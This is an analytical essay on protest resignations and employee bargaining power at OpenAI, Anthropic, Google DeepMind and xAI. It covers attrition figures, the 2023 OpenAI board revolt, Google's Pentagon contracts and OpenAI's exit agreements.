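In the second week of February 2026, four prominent people left three companies, and journalists treated them as a group. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) presented the exits as evidence of tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue. Only Hitzig's exit clearly fits that description. Wu and Ba said friendly goodbyes to xAI, which had by then lost half its founding members. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic. That sounds like a criticism of the company, but he did not say which decisions he meant.

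Hitzig was much more specific. Scripps News reported that she feared advertising built on people's private conversations with ChatGPT could shape their behaviour in ways that nobody yet understands or can prevent. She also thought that OpenAI might already be weakening its principles to keep users engaged, which could make them more dependent on the chatbot. She was protesting against her employer, but not over human extinction or the pace of research, so she probably doesn't belong in a count of employees who fear losing control of AI.

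Tech Brew mentioned two other changes at OpenAI that week that were not resignations. The company had dissolved a seven-person team responsible for keeping its AGI work true to its founding mission. The team's leader said the work was finishing and became chief futurist. OpenAI had also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

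Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind is the clearest case of an employee trying to change a company's decision before leaving. He objected to a Pentagon deal that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments do not bind the company, and he announced in July that he could not stay in good conscience.

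Coxon left Anthropic in September, and Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He thought this guaranteed some failures, and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quoted his view that the work now needs "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wanted AI companies to plan as nuclear plant operators do, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening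 its safety practices.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around that time do not belong in the count, because they did not choose to leave. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch's report on Robinson's resignation did not link it to the dismissals.

Zarkesh left Anthropic before Coxon resigned, or at about the same time, but he said nothing in public until late November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He still believes that the founders were sincere, but he worries about where that sincerity leads. If staff think that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to give up safety commitments that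 might slow it down. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, because a kinder view would make their own haste harder to justify.

Three of these four autumn critics, counting O'Callahan at Google, worked on making AI more powerful. Coxon trained models. Zarkesh first researched how to teach models to use computers and later led an infrastructure team. O'Callahan's team designed chips. The best-known people who left in 2024 mostly worked on safety or governance, so the more recent cases are evidence, though weak because there are only three, that discontent has spread to people who did not take their jobs to work on AI risk.

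It is harder to say whether protest resignations have become more common. By the more generous count, about six people left OpenAI with public criticism in 2024 or soon after. Four people from three companies did something similar in the autumn of 2026, which looks like a faster pace. But the companies are also much larger now, and after Coxon's resignation drew worldwide attention, a departing employee with a complaint could expect reporters to be interested.

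### Protests as a share of leavers and staff

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and 10 per cent of them leave each year. If five of those 500 leavers publish a protest, the protesters are 1 per cent of leavers and 0.1 per cent of staff. The other 495 may have left for a better offer, to care for a sick parent, or because of private misgivings about the company, and the five protests don't show how many left for each reason.

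Anthropic seems to lose far fewer people than this. Its stock-market filing gave "regrettable attrition" of 1 per cent over the 12 months to September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Companies generally use that term for the loss of people they wanted to keep, so Anthropic's total turnover, which also includes dismissals and departures that managers welcomed, must be somewhat higher.

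Converting the percentage into a number of people requires a headcount, and published figures differ. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeated an outside estimate of more than 2,500 employees, about half the number used by analysts of the company's share awards. The larger number fits the company's accounts much better. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over 12 months, and revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Dividing the $33 billion by the $6.6 million gives at least 5,000 employees.

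Anthropic had also tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. If it ended the period with about 5,300 staff, its average over the year was perhaps 3,500. One per cent would then be about 35 people if the company used the average, or 53 if it used the final headcount.

Sharma, Zarkesh and Coxon all left within those 12 months. They are less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but if Anthropic had wanted to keep all three, they would make up between 6 and 9 per cent of its regrettable departures. Almost nobody at Anthropic resigns in protest, but the company loses so few people it wants to keep that public critics would not be a negligible share of them. With only three cases, one more or one fewer would change that percentage a lot.

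The departure rate also depends on the comparison group. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent of Anthropic's workforce over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. All three critics did technical work, so it is fairer to compare them with the company's roughly 3,000 technical staff, of whom they make up about 0.1 per cent. A single departure would be a much larger share of the safety researchers alone, and a team of 30 could lose half its members while the company-wide rate stayed near 1 per cent.

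Anthropic credits its culture for the low figure. That may be partly right, but rapid hiring and the approaching stock-market listing could also explain it. When a company triples in a year, around two-thirds of its staff have been there for less than 12 months, and people seldom leave a job so soon. Employees who left would also have forfeited shares just before a very large listing. The figure covers the 12 months to September, and the shares began trading in November, so the following year's figure will be a better test of how many people want to stay.

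Length of service is just as hard to interpret. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Heavy turnover could explain this, but so could rapid hiring with little turnover. The companies could settle the question by publishing the share of a given quarter's hires who remained after two years, with separate figures for safety and capabilities staff.

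We can't generalise from Anthropic's 1 per cent to the other companies. xAI had lost half its co-founders by February 2026, and OpenAI's experience with its long-term safety staff was clearly different. We also can't infer much from the figure about how Anthropic's remaining employees feel.

### Where the leavers go

Some employees leave an AI company but keep working on frontier AI. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Sutskever started his own AI company. Leike withdrew his support from OpenAI, but a rival gained his work on model safety. People who think OpenAI is unusually careless will see this as an improvement, while those who think nobody should be building the technology will see little change.

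Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, for about three years, before his few months at Anthropic. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported in November that he planned to work for a non-profit organisation. Kokotajlo founded one after he left OpenAI. Sharma hoped to study poetry. The industry loses more from these choices than from a move to a competitor, because the person's skills no longer go into frontier models anywhere.

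Madry, by contrast, returned to OpenAI in October after leaving in May 2026. When he left, he said he wanted to invent what should come next as AI changed the economy, and La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) noted that he had said little else about his reasons. On his return, he said that AI progress had entered a different regime and that solving the safety problems of more capable systems had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had asked him to return and work on the pace of progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy.

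Worry about AI can lead people to join a company as well as leave it, but the press mostly reports departures. To know whether OpenAI has more or fewer safety-minded staff than a year ago, one would also have to count arrivals, returns and internal transfers, and weight them all by seniority, since Madry alone may have more influence than several junior researchers.

### Objecting without leaving

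Many employees withdraw some support but stay in their jobs. Nolan reported that several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with his warning and remained at Anthropic. At Google, more than 250 people backed Turner's petition against the Pentagon deal, and he is the one the press identified as having resigned over it. Others may have resigned without publicity, but even if ten did, more than nine in ten of the petitioners stayed after Google declined to make its commitments binding.

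This doesn't show that they were insincere. A signature is evidence that someone agrees with a text and will let other people know it. Signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it is less risky when hundreds of colleagues sign too, because a company cannot easily punish them all. We can't tell from the petition whether some of the 250 accepted Google's assurances, thought the contract wrong but not wrong enough to give up a career, or were waiting for a better moment.

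A letter that the chief executive also supports, such as one asking for a coordinated slowdown, is even weaker evidence of who would leave. A letter would be more informative if it set a condition and a deadline. If 200 researchers wrote that they would resign on a certain date unless the company published a particular test result, outsiders could wait for the date and see how many meant it. Signing would also be much riskier, which is presumably why petitions seldom take this form.

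Anonymous surveys would be a better way to learn what the silent majority thinks than journalists' interviews with self-selected employees, provided that someone independent chose the sample. Companies already survey their staff on other subjects. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined employment records with staff surveys and 17 interviews to study how AI affects work and hiring. In April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said that they were hiring less because of AI. Researchers could ask the same employees whether the company should train its next model.

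A useful survey would also have to ask what employees are prepared to do, because the most worried may not be the closest to defecting. An employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might still think her company is the best one to build the technology, while another who puts it at 1 per cent might be ready to leave over a weapons contract.

### People whom the counts miss

The largest gap in the evidence is employees who leave without publicly saying why. If Zarkesh had not published his letter, his departure would have looked like any other. He writes that he did not see how much of his reasoning was motivated until he had left, and that hundreds of conversations outside the company strengthened his doubts. An exit interview in August might therefore have recorded a milder complaint than the one he made in November. He is also a slightly awkward example of someone leaving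 in protest, because he formed some of his present objections after he left.

Employees also tend to leave some time after they become discontented. Kokotajlo began thinking about leaving OpenAI before its board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, but he stayed until April 2024 and later regretted not leaving sooner. If others take as long to decide, the resignations of late 2026 partly reflect what employees thought that spring, and any resignations prompted by the autumn's events may not come until well into 2027.

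Publicised departures, by contrast, are easy to overcount, because the same few people keep appearing in the coverage. A late-2026 article about Turner also listed Coxon, Sharma, Leike and Kokotajlo, so a reader could think it reported five new departures when two were more than two years old. Robinson's resignation led to an essay by him and reports by several news organisations, some of which summarised one another. Reporters also have a reason to describe an ambiguous farewell as a warning, as happened with the xAI co-founders in February. Some people who leave may also have a motive for citing safety. One participant in the online dispute about OpenAI suggested that it sounds better than admitting to poor performance, but gave no example.

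Nobody can count the people who never applied to AI companies because they were concerned about the risks. A talented engineer who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build may work elsewhere, and the companies lose as much as if she had resigned. Such refusals don't appear in attrition figures and even lower them, because the people most likely to quit in protest never joined.

Recruiters may strengthen or weaken this effect. Anthropic reportedly asks applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Candidates who honestly say they would be happy with that are probably more willing than most to accept a slowdown. They may also be more inclined to trust the company, and so slower to leave if it doesn't slow down.

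## How much bargaining power AI researchers have

AI researchers' bargaining power depends on how much they can harm a company by leaving or refusing work, compared with how much the company would lose by giving way. A company can ignore a few protest resignations if it can easily fill the jobs, but not if each one sets back its research. Researchers who act together can do an AI company enormous damage. One researcher acting alone usually can't, and a safety researcher's departure may not delay the company's work at all.

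### Why researchers are hard to replace

Roy Bahat, the investor who thinks only employees have real leverage over large technology companies, applied the idea to AI in early 2025 in Brookings' *Researchers United?*. He argued that thousands of people could do most jobs at a company like Airbnb, but an AI company needs people who can run tens of thousands of chips together and who understand the mathematics deeply. An accomplished technologist had once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat thought the number had since grown, but that very few people could improve on the best models, and he estimated that the standouts earned $5 million or more a year. A company can't quickly hire more of them, because their training takes years.

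Bahat also expected researchers to use this power well, because they hear more criticism than executives do, have less pride at stake in changing their minds and have less reason to maximise the share price. The last reason is much weaker now that Anthropic's staff hold an average of tens of millions of dollars each in equity.

Bahat acknowledged that perhaps no employee alone can stop the release of a risky model. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control that money. When people resign because they cannot change the company's direction, others replace them. Researchers also have to organise before they can use their collective power, and Bahat thought they had barely begun. As a venture capitalist, he sees how hard it is for AI companies to hire. But he may also profit when researchers leave to found companies, which he presents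 as one way they can exert influence.

Pay has since risen enough to make his $5 million look less exceptional. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of OpenAI's finances in 2025, which found that stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees. That was 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. Anthropic's staff now cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Both figures are company-wide averages that include sales staff.

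A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese job market, thinks only about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. They know how large to make the model, how to mix the data and which tricks work. Researchers call this knowledge the recipe, and people learn it mostly from failed experiments, which can cost tens of millions of yuan each, so few companies can afford to teach it. Researchers take the recipe with them when they leave, and some people reveal parts of it in job interviews.

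The headhunter's 200 and Bahat's 100 are guesses about different groups at different times. But Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, so on either estimate, the argument that extreme scarcity gives employees bargaining power applies to only a few of them.

High pay also makes a researcher who wants to leave the industry seem more powerful than she is. Ning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI salaries, argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Part of the salary therefore pays for keeping her away from competitors. If she leaves for a non-profit, her employer loses her work, but no rival gains it. Threatening to join a rival would give her more bargaining power, but a researcher who fears a race between AI companies should be especially reluctant to do that.

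Some evidence suggests that companies can survive losing many researchers. Ning cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Meta carried on, but by the summer of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper on its Llama model still worked there, and disappointing models had damaged its reputation in AI. The departures may have caused the disappointing models, or the other way round.

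### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

Employees have once forced a frontier AI company to reverse a major decision, in less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. It claimed that Altman had not been consistently candid with it but gave no details in public. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest.

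Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. When those talks failed, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and made it clear their colleagues could follow. By then a letter was circulating in the company, whose signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* counts about 500 early signatories, including several executives. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and three directors were still holding out.

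Mobile World Live reported that the staff also wanted Brockman back and proposed two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Ilya Sutskever signed the letter even though, as a board member, he had helped decide to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board chaired by Taylor. That Friday, Hetzner (2023) described the drama as over, or at least paused.

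The signatories had nearly everything in their favour. They could easily carry out their threat, because Microsoft had offered them jobs under Altman. Their senior managers agreed with them. OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft would not oppose his return. Investors may also have helped to write the petition. A Fortune columnist (2023) understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it, and noted that these firms might lose their whole investment.

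Employees also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. No one can say how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many to save the sale, and how many because almost everyone around them had signed.

Employees who wanted OpenAI to slow down would have almost none of these advantages. The chief executive and the investors would oppose them, success would probably lower the value of their shares, and moving to another AI company would defeat their purpose. So although the revolt is good evidence that a united staff can win, it is much weaker evidence that a worried minority can.

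The episode is also an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that employees will hold a chief executive to account, because the staff used their power to stop a board that said it was exercising oversight. Some of them were surely objecting to a badly explained decision and would have accepted a better one. But the signatories must have included people who worked on AI's dangers. Only 23 employees did not sign, and Daniel Kokotajlo counted 30 or so long-term safety specialists at OpenAI, so if both numbers are right, at least seven of the specialists signed.

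Anthropic's rules could let something similar happen by vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders would hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and other employees would receive shares with voting rights on only a few questions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees therefore have a formal say in whether the founders can escape the trust's control, but apparently no comparable power to restrain the founders.

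### A rough price for a walkout

A simple model helps show when a threat to leave is serious. The number of months of progress a company loses is roughly the share of its research output that the departing researchers produced, multiplied by the number of months it takes to replace them. If researchers who produce 10 per cent of the output leave and replacing them takes six months, the company loses about 0.6 months of progress, or 18 days. If the replacements arrive steadily over the six months, it loses about half that.

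On the same assumptions, the resignation of one researcher out of 1,000 equally productive ones delays the company by just over four hours. If she is ten times as productive as her colleagues, the delay is nearly two days. Because the lost labour is negligible, a lone resignation can influence the company only through publicity or its effect on colleagues.

In this model, a company's response to a demand also depends on whether agreeing would delay it less than a walkout would. Suppose the company cares only about speed, and a walkout would delay it by 18 days. It should agree to publish a safety report if that takes a week, but refuse to delay its next model by three months. For a walkout to delay it by three months, half of its research output would have to vanish for six months. Real companies also care about avoiding embarrassment and keeping their staff, so they may concede more than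 this. But the difference in delay helps explain why employees can more easily win a report than a pause.

The estimate is much too low for some departures. Ten per cent of the researchers may include the only people who understand how to keep a large training run from failing. If their absence holds up half of the company's research for six months, the company loses three months of research. A walkout can also damage trust throughout the company. If the first 10 per cent persuade another 10 per cent to follow, and recruits become so wary that replacing everyone takes nine months, the company loses 1.8 months, three times the original figure.

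In other cases the estimate is too high. If a shortage of computing power limits research, the researchers who stay can each use more of the chips and get more done. Managers can also move people from minor projects to urgent ones. And the field as a whole may lose nothing if the researchers who leave join a competitor.

### What safety staff have instead

Safety staff have little bargaining power by this measure, since most of their work doesn't speed up the next model. But some do work that the company can't easily sell a product without, such as training models to follow instructions. Others run tests before each release and could delay a launch by refusing, if the company wouldn't launch without the results.

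Their credibility matters more, because outsiders find it hard to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate and take notice when someone who was paid to judge them says they are not. Timing can add to the effect. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to disclose their risks to investors before listing, just as their own employees were asking colleagues whether to keep working on something so dangerous. Jacob Coxon, the best known of these employees, had trained models, so people outside safety teams can be believed too.

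Safety staff also know things that outsiders don't, though perhaps less than outsiders imagine. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about whether to join these companies, argues that a new recruit is unlikely to add much to the chance of somebody inside sounding the alarm at a critical moment, because companies reserve the most sensitive information for senior people and will probably restrict it further as the stakes rise. An insider also gets only one chance to raise the alarm, and needs clear evidence when she does. By the same reasoning, a senior safety researcher is worth far more as a potential witness than several junior ones.

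Researchers may get the most bargaining power from their influence on recruitment at a company that sells itself on safety. TechRepublic reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's enormous offers and said that Meta was trying to buy something that could not be bought, "alignment with the mission". If people join Anthropic for its mission, the company depends on respected safety researchers to vouch for it and would have more to lose than Meta if they stopped.

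The same data leave room for doubt, because the analysts attributed part of the flow to Anthropic being the fashionable new company. Anthropic was also only slightly better at keeping people, with 80 per cent of its recruits from 2021 to early 2023 still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind. A better test would be whether more candidates turn down job offers after a prominent safety researcher leaves, but the companies don't publish that.

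### Who is left after the worried people leave

Departures also change a team's makeup. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 are seriously concerned about the risks. Fifteen of them leave, and the company hires 15 replacements from a pool in which 10 per cent share the concern. On average, 1.5 of the newcomers will be concerned, so the concerned share falls from 30 to 16.5 per cent. The team's outlook has changed permanently, even if its output returns to normal within months.

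People who argue about quitting often disagree about how concerned the replacements would be. A reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?* expected them to care far less, while Bahat thought that they often hold similar ideas. The calculation does not depend much on who is right. The share of concerned staff would fall to 19.5 per cent if 30 per cent of the newcomers were concerned, as in the original team, and to 15 per cent if none were.

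Whether the departures did harm depends on whether concerned employees can change what the company does. If 30 of them could get a dangerous project stopped and 16 could not, the departures were a disaster. If management would have overruled 30 as easily as 16, the team's lost caution mattered very little, and whatever the 15 achieve by speaking or working outside is a gain. Supporters of leaving also point out that a resignation can affect the people who stay. In this example, persuading 14 of the 70 unconcerned colleagues would bring the concerned share back above 30 per cent, but nobody knows whether one in five would change their mind.

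Rapid hiring can reduce the share of concerned employees more than resignations do. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Using the same invented percentages, if 30 per cent of the original staff and 10 per cent of the newcomers were concerned, the share would have fallen to about 13.5 per cent without any resignations. Anthropic's recruits may well be more concerned than that. Still, an employee who wants to keep her company cautious should probably pay as much attention to whom it hires as to who quits.

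### Whether AI is making researchers replaceable

All of this bargaining power depends on companies needing people to improve their models, and the companies are trying to reduce that need. Mint reports that Anthropic's models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also announced in September that its Claude model "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

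Anthropic intends to go much further. Mowshowitz reads its plan for investors as centred on "closing the loop", or having AI systems build better AI systems, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If models could do most of the work of researchers who leave, replacing those researchers might take two months instead of six. A walkout by 10 per cent of researchers would then delay progress by about six days.

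That hasn't happened yet. Writing code is only part of research, so someone who produces 45 times as much code has not made 45 times as many discoveries. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, but by its own measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that AI can't yet improve itself in the full sense.

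The companies' hiring is better evidence than any benchmark of how much they still need researchers, because a company close to replacing them would have less reason to pay them high salaries. Anthropic now has nearly 3,000 technical staff, more than three times its entire workforce at the end of 2024. When it filed to go public, it had over 600 open positions and offered senior software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000. It warned investors that competition for qualified employees is exceptionally intense, according to The Free Press Journal. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that Anthropic lists failing to keep key staff as a risk.

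But this evidence is a weak guide to 2027, because companies hire for the work they have now, and much of the pay comes from share awards that have risen sharply in value since the companies granted them. Some of Anthropic's machine-learning managers were already hiring less in April because of AI. A shortage of money could also weaken researchers' bargaining power before automation does. Ning points out that the pay depends on the cash of a few large buyers, and that Amazon was about to spend more on data centres and other assets than its operations bring in.

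Automation will probably weaken some employees' bargaining power sooner than others'. According to Ning, companies pay a premium for whatever is currently limiting their progress, and a person's market value falls when the bottleneck moves, even if she is as good as ever. Engineers who mainly write code are likely to lose leverage first. People who choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong may gain some for a while, because each of them directs far more work than before.

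Power would then rest with fewer people, who would be easier to organise but also easier for a company to win over with money or promotion. A strike would also do less damage if the models could keep running experiments while the company looked for replacements. OpenAI's board couldn't have run the company in 2023 with only the 23 people who hadn't signed, but a future board might manage with that few for quite some time.

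## What employee pressure changed from 2018 to spring 2026

Employees won several disputes with AI companies before the summer of 2026, mostly over contracts and employment terms, and usually when someone more powerful was pushing for the same change. Google gave up a drone contract in 2018. OpenAI stopped threatening to take away departing employees' shares in 2024, and kept its non-profit formally in charge in 2025. The people who pressed for these changes had far less support than the near-unanimous campaign that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023, so these cases are a better guide than his return to what a worried minority can do.

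### Google's promise about weapons

Google's dealings with the Pentagon are the best long-run test of whether a concession to employees lasts. In April 2018, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Their letter, reproduced in the Software Ethics Casebook, also asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Nearly 4,000 people had signed an internal petition by May, when about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a separate letter of support.

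On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. She had also promised not to pursue similar Pentagon work, according to a celebratory email to the signatories described in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google then issued principles for its AI work, which ruled out weapons as well as any surveillance in breach of international norms.

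Google let the contract run out and did not rule out all military work, which was less than the employees had asked for. Letting the contract run out was also an easier concession, since Google did not have to break an agreement. The Pentagon still got its technology. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* notes that Palantir and other contractors, including Anthropic until recently, took over the Maven work.

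Google gave up its restraint in stages listed by The Next Web. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing a global competition for leadership in AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot based on Google's Gemini model, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the unclassified systems of the Pentagon's three million staff. The classified contract followed in April.

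Google was back in large-scale military computing after four and a half years, and its weapons pledge lasted a little over six and a half. An employee who wanted Google out of the business of war for good had lost. But six years is a long time in AI, and someone who mainly fears what the companies will do before 2030 would be very happy with a promise that held that long.

Google had also become much less tolerant of protest. In 2024 employees campaigned against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google supplies technology to Israel, including its military. Google fired more than two dozen of the protesters and kept the contract. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that after the employees' 2018 victory, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network,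 which made it harder for employees to organise again.

### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused in February because it wanted contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Anthropic's staff had little reason to pressure the company, since it had already taken the position that protesters elsewhere wanted.

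OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms after publicly supporting Anthropic's limits. Some of its employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

It is hard to tell how much the renegotiation achieved. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But he had seen only the part that OpenAI published, and other clauses might undermine the guarantee. OpenAI also said that it kept full control of its technical safeguards, but it had said the same about the original February deal, so this was not a result of the protests. Customers were also cancelling their subscriptions, and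 no one can separate the effect of those cancellations from that of the staff's objections.

More than 900 Google employees publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's limits, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. More than 100 made a similar request to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had posted criticism of mass surveillance on social media in February. A Google DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly said Google would not give in to the Pentagon and had urged staff to trust them.

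On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject all classified military work, arguing that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified systems. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Staff learned of it from news stories they passed around in group chats.

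Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Bullock pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful military decisions and agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. On the available evidence, Google's limits are weaker than OpenAI's, even though hundreds of Google employees protested before the signing.

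The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter as many as the Maven petition, although Google had grown a great deal since then. One reason may be that Google never clearly told its staff about the negotiations, so many did not know there was anything to sign. Laura Nolan thought layoffs across the industry had also weakened employees' influence.

Neither explanation seems sufficient to me. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that within days the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering its classified networks. If Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had seven suppliers. It had also just punished Anthropic for refusing. The contract was probably worth little to Google. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* cites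 a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million each. But giving way to the employees could have put much more of Google's government business at risk.

By May, the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune hoped only that staff could use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency. Others left, and some of their colleagues tried to form a union. A Google director resigned in June, saying management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*). Alex Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, left in July.

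*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and began to question her role when she learned about Nimbus. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday. She resigned in October, telling colleagues that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall. The BBC found several other DeepMind staff who had left or were preparing to leave, as Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) and EconoTimes noted. In 2018, Google made a concession within weeks after about a dozen resignations, but this time it still had the contract six months later.

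### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024, pressure from a few former employees and leaked documents led OpenAI to abandon a policy in less than a week. The company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

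Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox articles, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length. In two cases Vox examined, the former employee had seven days to decide whether to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people signed, but when one man declined and took legal advice, OpenAI warned him that it could stop him from selling his shares.

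Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, the week the Superalignment team's leaders resigned. Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that he and other senior executives had signed, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he did know. On 22 May, executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

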